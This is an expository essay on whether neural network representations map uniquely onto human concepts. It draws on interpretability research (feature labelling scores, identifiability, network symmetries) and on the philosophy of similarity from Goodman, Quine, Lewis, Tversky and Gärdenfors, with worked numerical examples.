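# Is There One Correct Mapping from Neural Network Representations to Human Concepts?

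## What does it mean to match a network's internals to a human concept?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of steps called layers. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers that govern each step. A network can therefore sort photographs correctly without its makers knowing how it does so. The field of interpretability tries to find out, and much of its work involves labelling parts of a network's inner state with words people already have, such as "dog", "negation" or "French". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this practice, which is older than the field's name, to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton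 found neurons in small networks that encoded recognisable properties of the things the networks had learned about. Researchers still dispute whether such a match can be uniquely correct or always depends on choices the researcher makes beforehand.

### Activations, features and concepts

A layer with only three neurons (real layers have thousands) would produce three numbers for a photograph x, say h(x) = (2, 0, 1). This list is the layer's activation, and we can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Reading a single neuron means reading along one axis, but a researcher can also read along a slanted line. For example, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) combines the first and third neurons, and the activation's component along it is the weighted sum 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Another photograph, with activation (0, 3, 0), has a component of zero along that direction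 because the second neuron's weight is zero.

The neuron and the slanted direction each yield one number per input, so each is a function f(x). Any such candidate unit is a feature. A concept is also a function, c(x), which measures how far a property applies to input x. For the concept "dog", c(x) is 1 for a photograph of a dog, 0 for a photograph without one, and something in between for a photograph too blurry to be sure. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines concepts this way, and in practice human annotators or a second model supply the values. Barez and colleagues define concepts more broadly, as any distinct, reusable units of information, whether or not people have words for them.

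Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the network and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle, and what it represents is the content. Here, "feature" always means the vehicle, and "concept" means the content that someone proposes for it.

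### The labelling formula

With both sides written as functions, labelling a feature becomes a search:

ĉ = arg max sim(f, c), over all concepts c in a set C

The formula selects the concept in a list C that best fits the feature f, as measured by a score, sim. Yan and colleagues show that many published labelling methods are instances of this formula and differ mainly in the score they use.

We can work out how much the score matters from two cases that Yan and colleagues simulate separately to study sampling error. Suppose the concepts in these cases are both candidate matches for one feature, which is active on 5% of inputs. Concept A also applies to 5% of inputs, and both are present on 3% of inputs. Concept B applies to only 0.1% of inputs, and the feature is active on 90% of those.

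| Score | What it measures | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all inputs on which feature and concept agree | 0.96 | 0.951 |
| Recall | share of the concept's inputs on which the feature is active | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Precision | share of the feature's active inputs to which the concept applies | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| Intersection over union | inputs with both, divided by inputs with at least one | 0.43 | 0.018 |

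The feature's label is B if we score by recall and A if we score by any of the other three measures. The two labels have nearly the same accuracy, and even a concept that never applied would reach 0.95, because the feature is inactive on 95% of inputs. Either label is reasonable, depending on whether someone needs the feature to fire on every instance of the concept (recall) or needs the concept to be present when the feature fires (precision).

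The match also depends on which inputs are used. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly stands for lung opacity but in fact responds to markings that one hospital prints on its images. If every opaque lung in the test set came from that hospital, and every clear one from elsewhere, the two concepts would take the same values on every image, and every score would rate them equally. More data of the right kind helps, and Yan and colleagues prove how much. For a finite list C and a random sample of inputs, the label that scores best on the sample scores nearly as well on the whole population as the best label in the list. With accuracy as the score, 1,000 candidate concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the gap is at most about 0.046. Concepts A and B differ by only 0.009 in accuracy, so guaranteeing the better of the two by this bound would take roughly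 250,000 images. The theorem assumes that the score and population have already been chosen, and it doesn't help choose them.

The label also depends on the list C. An arg max always returns something, so if C contains only "dog" and "car" and the feature responds to fur, the label will be "dog". The choice of f matters too. Yan and colleagues allow it to be a neuron, a direction or some other unit. Even a single neuron in many image networks produces a grid of values, one for each region of the picture, so researchers take the average or the maximum to get a single number to compare with c(x).

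### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into parts and then ask what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it.

To build a linear probe, a researcher starts with a concept, gathers inputs for which c(x) is known, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·h(x) + b predicts c(x). The weights form a direction in activation space, which is the proposed match for the concept.

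A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns from the activations without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. For the three-neuron layer, the dictionary might have a dozen entries, and (2, 0, 1) might become 2.24 times the entry (0.89, 0, 0.45). Researchers label the entries afterwards. Whether a second training run would yield the same dictionary is an empirical question.

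In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the network is running, for instance from (2, 0, 1) to (2, 0, 0) or to values copied from a run on another input, and records the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues build this test into their definition of a feature, which must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect the behaviour associated with it. The labelling formula includes this causal condition only if someone writes it into the score. A neuron that activates for dogs but has no effect on anything downstream therefore counts as a "dog" feature under a purely correlational score but not under the causal definition.

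### Identifiable up to what?

A result can depend on a choice without being arbitrary, as temperature shows. If yesterday was 45°F and today is 90°F, today's number is twice yesterday's. In Celsius the readings are 7.2 and 32.2, and the ratio is about four and a half. "Twice as warm" is therefore an artefact of the scale, but "warmer" holds on both scales, as does the claim that one rise in temperature was double another. A transformation that leaves a quantity unchanged is called an invariance of that quantity. Stanley Smith Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classifies scales by the transformations they allow. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which x can be replaced by ax + b (with a positive) without losing anything of substance. In current terms, temperature readings are identifiable up to that class of transformations, meaning that the physical facts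 fix everything about them except the zero point and the size of a degree.

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) named two fundamental problems of measurement. The representation problem is whether numbers can stand for the thing being measured at all, and the uniqueness problem is how much freedom remains in assigning them. For a network and a concept, a successful probe or a high score addresses representation but not uniqueness.

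Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to networks in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Suppose two training runs of one model both reach the best possible result and give representations h₁ and h₂. The representation is identifiable up to a class of transformations if, for any two such runs, some transformation T in the class turns h₂ into h₁, so that h₁(x) = T(h₂(x)). Nelson and colleagues also allow a small error, since exact agreement is unrealistic.

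Which claims about a representation are meaningful then depends on how large the class of allowed transformations is. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives an example with a small class, in which the recovered values are the original ones reordered and rescaled: the first is twice the original third, the second is minus the original first, and the third is half the original second. Original values of (2, 0, 1) become (2, −2, 0). Each recovered value still depends on exactly one original, so every label carries over once someone has worked out the reordering. A rotation, however, can mix the originals. Turning the plane of the first and third axes by 45 degrees changes (2, 0, 1) to roughly (0.71, 0, 2.12), whose first and third values each combine the original first and third. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, but not claims like "the first neuron carries *dog*". If a representation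 is identifiable only up to rotation, claims about its single neurons depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, just as "twice as warm" depends on the choice of temperature scale.

Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where different runs produce the same representation, from structural identifiability, where the representation matches the factors that generated the data. A model could learn the same representation on every run, but one that doesn't match those factors.

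### Three candidate answers

One mapping might be uniquely correct because the network's own structure favors it. This idea has a technical basis in layers that apply an operation to each neuron's value separately, such as setting negative values to zero. Such operations treat the neuron axes differently from any rotated set, which makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", and *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes fundamental units that belong to the representation space and do not depend on a particular architecture. On this view, a similarity score is a tool for finding units that already exist.

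Others hold that every mapping depends on a chosen criterion. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means very little unless we specify how they are alike. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have a single true decomposition and would judge each proposal by how well it serves explanation, prediction and control in a given research context. Choosing the criterion may take only one line of code. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a method that represents each input by its similarity to a set of reference examples. Measuring similarity by the angle between activations makes the result insensitive to any change that preserves angles, while another measure would make it insensitive to other changes.

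An intermediate position is that a defensible criterion, once stated, narrows the possible mappings to a specified class. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and ask which assumptions suffice to recover them up to simple symmetries such as relabelling. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves recovery first up to linear mixing and then, under further conditions, up to reordering. For the criterion to be defensible, an assumption about how concepts are distributed needs its own justification, because it plays the same role here as the choice of score in the labelling formula.

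### No evidence, or no fact?

Squires and Ravikumar give a small example of two mappings that fit the same data. A unit is in state u half the time and in state v half the time. In one mapping, concepts A and B each occur half the time, A always produces u, and B always produces v. In the other, A occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while B occurs a quarter of the time and always produces v. Both mappings give the same frequencies of u and v, but v always signals B in the first and is equally likely to come from A or B in the second.

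One account may be true even though the evidence is too thin to show which, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. Barez and colleagues warn that several explanations of a network can pass every available test. They cite studies of small networks that had learned group operations, a generalised kind of arithmetic. One team explained the learned algorithm, a second found that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them.

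Indeterminacy, a stronger claim from W. V. O. Quine's work on translation, is that no fact makes one interpretation the correct one. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits everything the speaker says and does, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because one is never present without the other. Noam Chomsky objected that this was ordinary underdetermination, which occurs in every science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that even all the physical facts would not settle the translation, so there is no fact about which translation is right. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, accepted the rival interpretations but thought them harmless because they record the same facts in different ways, as Fahrenheit and Celsius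 do.

Davidson's comparison is persuasive where a rule converts one mapping into the other, as with reordered or rescaled features. It does not cover the X-ray neuron, because "lung opacity" and "hospital marking" are not two scales for one quantity. That case is underdetermination, which a researcher can resolve by testing the network on an image from another hospital. Quine's worry would apply to two mappings that no rule connects and no test separates. Quine's linguist had only a speaker's assent and dissent as evidence, whereas a researcher can record every activation in a network, alter any of them and run the same input again. If none of these tests could separate two such mappings, whatever made one of them correct would have to lie outside the network's present workings, for example in its training history or in its relation to the things its inputs depict.

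## Why did Goodman think similarity says nothing until its respects are named?

Scoring how well a feature fits a concept measures similarity, and so does comparing two networks' representations. Goodman thought similarity was a poor foundation for work of this kind. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), he called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and went through seven roles that philosophers had given it, arguing that something else fills each one.

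One of those jobs is explaining representation. Two dimes look alike, but neither is a picture of the other, and the same is true of two prints from one negative. Resemblance and reference together aren't enough either. Goodman imagines a page that begins with the phrase "the final seven words on this page" and ends with the same seven words. The opening phrase refers to the closing one and resembles it as closely as anything could, but it is not a picture of it. Likewise, resembling something in the world would not by itself make a network's internal state a picture of that thing.

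Similarity also fails to sort things into groups. A lowercase "a" looks more like a "d" than like a capital "A", and Goodman could find no shape that all a's share. He could say only that they are alike in being a's, which is circular. Two performances are of the same symphony if both follow the score, however different they sound, and whether two experiments are the same depends on the theory under test. Similarity doesn't explain metaphor either. A soft sound is like a soft material in some way, but so is every other sound.

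### Respects and circumstances

Goodman compares "these are similar" with "this is moving". Both are incomplete until we know in what respect the things are alike and what the object is moving relative to. Adding a frame of reference completes the claim about motion, but Goodman thinks adding a respect makes the word "similar" redundant. For example, "these bags are similar in being red" means only that both bags are red. He concludes that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled".

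Most comparisons involve several respects at once, and then someone has to decide how much each one matters. Goodman's example is baggage at an airport check-in. A spectator may notice shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and ownership. Suppose there are three bags:

| Bag | Appearance | Weight | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red suitcase | 23 kg | Oslo |
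| 2 | red suitcase | 8 kg | Rome |
| 3 | black holdall | 23 kg | Rome |

The spectator would say that bags 1 and 2 are the most alike, the pilot would say 1 and 3, and a passenger on the way to Rome would say 2 and 3, although they all agree about every property of every bag. Goodman also describes three glasses, two with colourless liquid and one with red. The colourless pair look most alike, but a thirsty person would stop grouping them together after learning that one of them holds hydrochloric acid and that the red liquid is water with a drop of dye.

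Even along a single dimension such as pitch, there is more than one way to judge similarity. Middle C vibrates about 262 times per second, the D above it 294 and the next C up 523. Middle C is closer to D in frequency, but many listeners would say it is more like the other C. Psychologists can map tones and colours by asking people to compare pairs, and Goodman accepts that such a map can become the standard measure if different methods agree. But he thinks the results create a measure of similarity rather than reveal one that already existed.

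### Building properties out of likenesses

In the 1920s Rudolf Carnap tried to define properties using only a relation of likeness, in which two things are alike if they share at least one quality. He hoped to recover a quality such as redness as a largest possible class of things that are all like one another.

In Goodman's counterexample, one disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and the third is half yellow and half red. Any two of them are alike in sharing a colour, so Carnap's method would count the class of all three as a quality, even though no colour is common to all three. The same thing could happen to a researcher who groups a network's inputs by pairwise similarity. Photographs of a dog in a car, a dog on a beach and a car on a beach would form a cluster with no concept common to all three.

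The method can also miss real properties. Every dog is an animal, so every dog is like every other animal in at least one way. The method picks out the largest classes of mutually similar things, so it finds the class of animals but not the class of dogs. In 2007, Hannes Leitgeb worked out the conditions under which the method recovers the original properties. One is that no property falls wholly inside another, but the properties we describe with ordinary words very often do.

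Carnap's procedure gives a definite answer, since a given pattern of likenesses has only one set of largest classes. But this set may differ from the properties that produced the likenesses. Similarly, representations can be statistically identifiable without being structurally identifiable.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Goodman's most general objection is that nobody can define similarity by counting shared properties. If one shared property is enough, everything is similar to everything else. Plums and lawnmowers, as the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin later pointed out, both weigh less than 10,000 kg, and also less than 10,001 kg. If similar things must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Nor can the number of shared properties measure how similar two things are, because every pair shares the same number.

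Satosi Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling in 1969, because it implies that the ugly duckling in Hans Christian Andersen's story is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The proof treats each property as the class of things that have it, so that "white" is the class of white things. With n objects there are 2ⁿ possible classes, since each object can be in or out. A class that contains two given objects can still include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so any two objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes.

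Suppose A and B are swans, C is the ugly duckling and D is a lawnmower. These four objects can form 16 classes, and each pair of objects shares four of them.

| Pair | Classes that contain both |
|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, C, D} |
| A and C | {A, C}, {A, B, C}, {A, C, D}, {A, B, C, D} |
| A and D | {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D}, {A, B, C, D} |

Four more classes contain A but not B, four contain B but not A, and four contain neither. (Goodman leaves out the empty class, so his total is 15.) If we define resemblance as the number of properties two objects share divided by the number that at least one of them has, the resemblance of every pair is 4/12, or one third.

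Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* proves the result for predicates, which are descriptions that are true or false of a thing. This avoids the objection that an arbitrary collection of things is not a property. Six basic predicates, from "lands one" to "lands six", describe the roll of a die, and combining them with "or" gives 2⁶ = 64 predicates. A two and a four are both even, and a two and a five are both prime, but each pair shares exactly 16 predicates.

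Even if we count only a few basic properties, such as colour and shape, how similar two things are depends on which properties we treat as basic. Suppose three cards show a red square, a red circle and a blue circle. The red square differs from the red circle in one respect and from the blue circle in two. Now describe the cards by their shape and by whether they are "matched", a word we invent for red squares and blue circles. The red square now differs from the blue circle only in shape, but from the red circle in both respects, so the order of similarity has reversed. The new description contains just as much information as the old one, because we can work out a card's colour from its shape and whether it is matched. "Matched" seems contrived, but counting properties doesn't explain why. Researchers face a version of this choice when they choose axes for describing a layer's activations,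 since two activations that agree on nearly every axis of one set may agree on few of another.

### Grue

Goodman found the same difficulty in prediction. Suppose an experiment gives the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and we want to predict y when x is 4. The straight line through the points gives 4. But the curve y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also passes through all three for any value of c, and it gives 4 + 6c. If c is 1, the prediction is 10. Any result would lie on some curve with the earlier points, which is why Goodman was confident that the future will be like the past but did not know in what way.

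His best-known example is the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Until that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims give different predictions for an emerald first examined after the date. We expect it to be green, but not simply because it will resemble the earlier ones, since a grue emerald would also resemble them, in being grue. The label on a feature is also a prediction about inputs that nobody has tried yet.

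### Natural kinds and natural properties

Quine (1969) answered that two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones would be if only one of the grue ones were green. Green things, or at least green emeralds, form a kind, and the predicates that support predictions are those that pick out kinds. Quine admitted that this general notion of similarity has a doubtful place in science, but he thought learning was impossible without it. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without some prior spacing of qualities, all stimuli would be equally alike and no creature could form a habit. His argument from the psychology of learning comes close to Watanabe's result.

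Quine suggested that the inborn standard works as well as it does because natural selection favored standards that fitted regularities in nature, and that science gradually replaces it with standards based on theory. In the scientific sense, things are similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine". Researchers can apply this idea to neural networks by swapping one internal state for another and checking whether the output changes. The evolutionary argument is harder to apply to networks, because evolution may have tuned our sense of similarity to fruit and predators, but our ancestors never encountered activation vectors. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in his *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that this seemed to be a problem for AI to evade rather than solve. Interpretability researchers have less room to evade it, because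 they report their findings as labels such as "dog".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a kind as natural if it reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. Goodman preferred to speak of relevant kinds, and Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, takes this to mean that different kinds are relevant to different purposes. For example, biologists can classify organisms by form and function or by evolutionary history, depending on what they want to know. Their purpose can determine the respect in which they compare two species, but it doesn't change the facts about whether those species share a recent ancestor.

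David Lewis wanted nature to choose the respect as well. He agreed with Goodman that any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, even if they are perfect duplicates. From this abundance he singled out a small number of natural properties, such as the mass and charge of particles, which physics discovers. Other properties can be natural to a lesser degree. Green would then be more natural than grue whatever anyone's interests were, and similarity would depend on sharing the natural properties. (Lewis also gave naturalness a part in fixing what words mean.)

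This answers Goodman if such a ranking exists and extends to the properties of everyday things. The charges of their particles don't explain why two dogs resemble each other, so an account of everyday similarity needs natural properties at the level of dogs. Blumson shows that some well-motivated ways of trimming the list of properties don't work. Keeping every property that at least one thing has still gives each pair a score of one third, and keeping only the most specific properties gives each pair a score of zero.

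The philosopher David Armstrong took a middle position, rejecting "or" properties but accepting "and" properties that something has. If red and square are properties and something is both, then "red and square" is also a property. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", which is a forbidden "or" property unless red and "red and square" are the same property. The same reasoning applies to square, so red and square would have to be one property. Each thing would then have only one property, and any two things that differ would have nothing in common.

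Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and give them weights. Each property has a peculiarity p between 0 and 1, and its weight is 1 − p. For two properties a and b that nothing can have together, he requires

p(a or b) ≥ p(a) + p(b)

It follows that "red or green" never weighs more than "red". Because the rule is an inequality, "yellow or purple" can be more peculiar than "red or orange" even if the four colours are equally natural. For our four objects, the rules allow us to give a weight of 1 to the class of swans and to every class with one member, ½ to each of the other five pairs, and 0 to every larger class. If we divide shared weight by total weight, the two swans now score 0.2, and a swan and the duckling score 0.1.

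The rules would equally permit us to give the extra weight to the class containing one swan and the lawnmower, which would make those two the closest pair. Blumson leaves open whether the weights should reflect importance to us, as Goodman thought, or objective naturalness, as Lewis did. He also acknowledges a remaining problem with quantities such as mass, where infinitely many properties carry weight and the sum becomes infinite. The choice of weights also matters for a single neuron that responds to both cats and cars, because it carries two concepts only if "cat or car" has too little weight to count as one.

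### How people weigh respects

Psychologists approached the matter by studying which respects people actually use. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, describes each object as a set of attributes. (He calls them features, but they are not parts of a network.) If A and B are the attributes of objects a and b, his contrast model is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The first term covers the attributes that a and b share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of attributes is, and θ, α and β are nonnegative weights. Tversky derives the formula from simpler assumptions, for example that adding a shared attribute makes two things more similar. He stresses that the formula defines a family of scales, one for each choice of weights.

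The model allows a to be more similar to b than b is to a, whereas distance is the same in both directions. Suppose the attributes North Korea and China share have a total weight of 6, those only North Korea has a weight of 2, and those only China has a weight of 8. If θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 6 − 1.6 − 1.6 = 2.8, while that of China to North Korea is 6 − 6.4 − 0.4 = −0.8. In Tversky's experiments, 66 of 69 people preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea. Two other groups rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between groups. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country was compared to the more prominent one.

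People also seem to give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity, and more to distinguishing features when they judge difference. In one group, 67% said West and East Germany were a more similar pair than Ceylon and Nepal. In another group, 70% said the two Germanies were the more different pair.

Tversky tested the influence of context by asking people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. He changed only one of the options:

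| Option | With Poland in the set | With Norway in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 49% | 14% |
| Hungary | 36% | 60% |
| Poland or Norway | 15% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that an attribute matters more when it helps to sort the options into groups. When Poland is an option, it pairs with Hungary and makes the political division of Europe stand out, which leaves Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, it pairs with Sweden and leaves Austria with Hungary. Tversky also found the effect when people ranked all the options, where an extra option cannot split the vote. Vote-splitting, with Norway taking choices away from Sweden, could therefore explain only part of the change. The effect averaged 9 percentage points over 20 such comparisons, which is smaller than in the Austrian example.

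A close relative of the contrast model shows how directly this bears on labelling a network. Tversky's ratio model divides the shared attributes by a weighted total:

S(a, b) = f(A ∩ B) / [f(A ∩ B) + αf(A − B) + βf(B − A)]

Let A be the inputs on which a feature is active, B the inputs to which a concept applies, and f(X) the share of all inputs that are in X. Depending on its weights, the formula gives three common scores for labelling features: intersection over union when α = β = 1, precision when α = 1 and β = 0, and recall when α = 0 and β = 1. In the earlier example of a feature with a common and a very rare candidate label, if α and β add up to 1, the rare label scores higher only when α is below about 0.01, so that activity without the concept is barely penalized.

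The contrast model needs a list of attributes to start from, and Tversky acknowledges that people compile a short list from everything they know about an object. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of the model, objects that we identify attributes by judging similarity, so nobody can fix the list in advance and independently of context. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for similarity*, accept much of this. They agree with Goodman that similarity is useful only if we can specify the respects, but they present evidence that comparing two things helps to determine those respects. They liken the two things to dancers who each have a repertoire but whose performance depends on who leads. On this account, respects are far from arbitrary, although they can differ from one pair to the next. This may affect people who judge labels for a network's features, because a proposed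 label can change what they notice in the images that activate the feature.

### Distances in a conceptual space

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors went back to measuring similarity by distance instead of counting properties. Each respect has its own space, such as a colour space with axes for hue, saturation and brightness, and the context determines which spaces matter and how far to stretch their axes. A natural property is a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. One way to get such regions is to choose a typical example of each property, called a prototype, and assign every point to the nearest prototype.

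Convexity gives a reason for preferring green to grue. In a space with hue on one axis and the date of first examination on the other, a straight line between two grue emeralds, a green one examined just before the critical date and a blue one examined long afterwards, passes through points that are green and after the date, which are not grue. Rotating the space or stretching its axes would not change this, because such transformations keep convex regions convex. It is therefore meaningful to ask whether a property is convex even in a representation that is identifiable only up to such linear changes.

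The boundaries between properties are less stable. Suppose one prototype is at (0, 0) and another at (3, 3). The point (2, 0) is 2 units from the first and about 3.2 from the second. If we double the scale of the first axis, the point moves to (4, 0) and the second prototype to (6, 3). The distances become 4 and about 3.6, so the point now belongs with the second prototype. If someone replaced the hue axis with one that swapped green and blue on the critical date, grue would be convex and green would not. Human colour vision gives us a reason to reject that axis. Researchers disagree about which axes are right for a network's activations.

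Dependence on context does not make any of these accounts vague. We can write the similarity of a and b in context C as S_C(a, b), where C specifies the attributes that count, their weights and the other things under comparison. For each C, the function can be exact. This formulation also weakens Goodman's complaint that naming the respect makes similarity superfluous. "Alike in being red" may reduce to "both red", but a score built from a dozen weighted attributes does not reduce to sharing any one of them. Goodman could reply that C now determines what counts as similar, and that he always said something had to.

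His critics would mostly agree that similarity needs this extra parameter, but it is still disputed whether anything objective sets it. Lewis thought nature did, while Goodman thought only people's shifting interests did, and experiments on people show how readily those interests shift. Unlike baggage and emeralds, a neural network offers one candidate for an objective standard, which is the effect of its activations on its outputs, since only some changes to the activations alter the outputs.

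## Which changes to a network's internals leave its behaviour the same?

A change to a network's weights can cancel the effect of a change to its activations, so two networks can give the same output for every input even though their activations differ. These changes are called symmetries, and they show how much of a mapping the network's behaviour does not determine. A claim that holds for only one of the two networks is about how that network stores its numbers, not about the function it computes.

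### Cancelling a change in the next layer

Suppose a later layer reads an activation h through a linear readout w, which produces the number w·h. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A and multiply w by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ, the result is

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h

so the output stays the same. Take A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the second number in a vector to the first. Its inverse transpose, [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], subtracts the first number from the second. The activation (2, 1) becomes (3, 1) and the readout (3, 1) becomes (3, −2), and the product is 7 both before and after.

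The angles between directions do change. Suppose the activation moves along (1, 0) when a photograph contains a dog and along (0, 1) when the scene is outdoors. The cosine between these directions is 0, which a researcher might take as a sign that the network represents the two concepts separately. Applying A leaves the first direction unchanged but turns the second into (1, 1), which raises the cosine to 0.71. The readouts for the two concepts also start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), but they become (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of −0.71. The computation is the same, but the concepts now seem related if we compare the activation directions and opposed if we compare the readouts.

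Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers often overlook this difference because computers store both kinds of vector as lists of the same length. In our example, the "dog" direction and the "dog" readout are identical at first. After the change they are (1, 0) and (1, −1), so their cosine drops from 1 to 0.71, but their product w·h is still 1. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting readouts into activation directions works consistently under every A unless someone first chooses how to measure angles and lengths.

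Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix A preserves some properties. Parallel directions stay parallel, a plane stays a plane, and if one readout could recover a concept from the original activations, another can recover it from the transformed ones.

### Where the neuron axes are special

Of the operations that layers apply to each neuron separately, the best known is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let z be the list of numbers that enters the ReLU. If we multiply z by A, later weights can cancel the change only if there is a matrix B such that ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z. We can find all such A in three steps:

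1. Let z be −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Then ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(Az) must be zero too. Since Az is minus the jth column of A, no entry of A can be negative.
2. Let z be +1 in position j instead. Now ReLU(Az) is the jth column of A and B ReLU(z) is the jth column of B, so B = A.
3. Let z be t in position j and −s in position k, with t and s positive. Row i of the condition becomes ReLU(tAᵢⱼ − sAᵢₖ) = tAᵢⱼ. If Aᵢⱼ and Aᵢₖ were both positive, the left side would be smaller than the right, so each row of A has at most one nonzero entry.

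An invertible matrix with these properties can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. The matrix from the earlier example does not have this form. It turns z = (1, −1) into (0, −1) and z = (−1, −1) into (−2, −1), and ReLU then maps both to (0, 0). Without the matrix, ReLU gives (1, 0) and (0, 0), and no later weights can restore that difference.

The neuron axes are a privileged basis in the sense that later weights can cancel a change only if it maps each axis onto an axis. Which of these changes are possible depends on the activation function. Tanh allows a neuron's sign to flip, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but it doesn't allow rescaling. A particular network can also have extra symmetries. If two ReLU neurons are positive on every input, the ReLU never changes their values, so we can mix them as if it weren't there.

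With a privileged basis, each neuron remains identifiable under the symmetries, but it may not stand for a single concept. The symmetries can also change the angles between activation vectors. For example, the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If we multiply the first neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the vectors become (20, 1) and (10, 2), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.99, but the network's output stays the same.

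### The residual stream and attention

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer reads from a running list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its result back. The reading and the writing are both linear. If these were the only operations on the stream, we could multiply everything written to it by any invertible matrix A, apply A⁻¹ before each read, and leave the network's behaviour the same.

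Most transformers, however, normalise the stream before each layer reads it. A common method, RMS normalisation, divides the vector by a multiple of its length. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, so normalisation shrinks them equally. Our matrix A turns them into (7, 4) and (1, −3), with lengths of about 8.1 and 3.2, so normalisation shrinks the first far more than the second. Later weights could correct for one vector but not for both. Rotations and reflections avoid this problem because they preserve every length. Rescaling the whole stream by one number also avoids it, because every length changes by the same factor. These changes all preserve angles, but they can still mix the neurons.

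Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues (2024) used this freedom to shrink trained language models in *SliceGPT*. They rotated the models' residual streams without affecting the outputs, then deleted the directions along which activations varied least. They also showed that an older form of normalisation, which first subtracts the average across neurons, is equivalent to the RMS form once the subtraction is built into the weights.

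Training can favour some axes even when the architecture doesn't. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found unusually large values along a few axes of the residual stream, which a random rotation would have spread across many axes. Their experiments pointed to Adam as the cause. This training algorithm adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones.

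Attention heads allow more freedom. A head compares a query vector, computed for one word, with key vectors, computed for other words, using only the dot products q·k. By the argument for readouts, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing these products. Yao and colleagues show that a widely used way of encoding word positions reduces this freedom but still leaves the angles between keys undetermined. They apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by comparing stored keys by cosine and discarding some of them. KeyDiff could discard different words in two networks that compute the same function. It may still work well, but the angles between keys can't explain the head's computation if they can change while the computation stays the same.

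| Place in the network | Changes that later weights can cancel | Example of what stays fixed | Example of what does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with ReLU | reordering, positive rescaling of each neuron | which inputs activate a neuron | cosine between activations |
| Residual stream with RMS normalisation | rotation, reflection, overall rescaling | cosine between activations | value of a single neuron |
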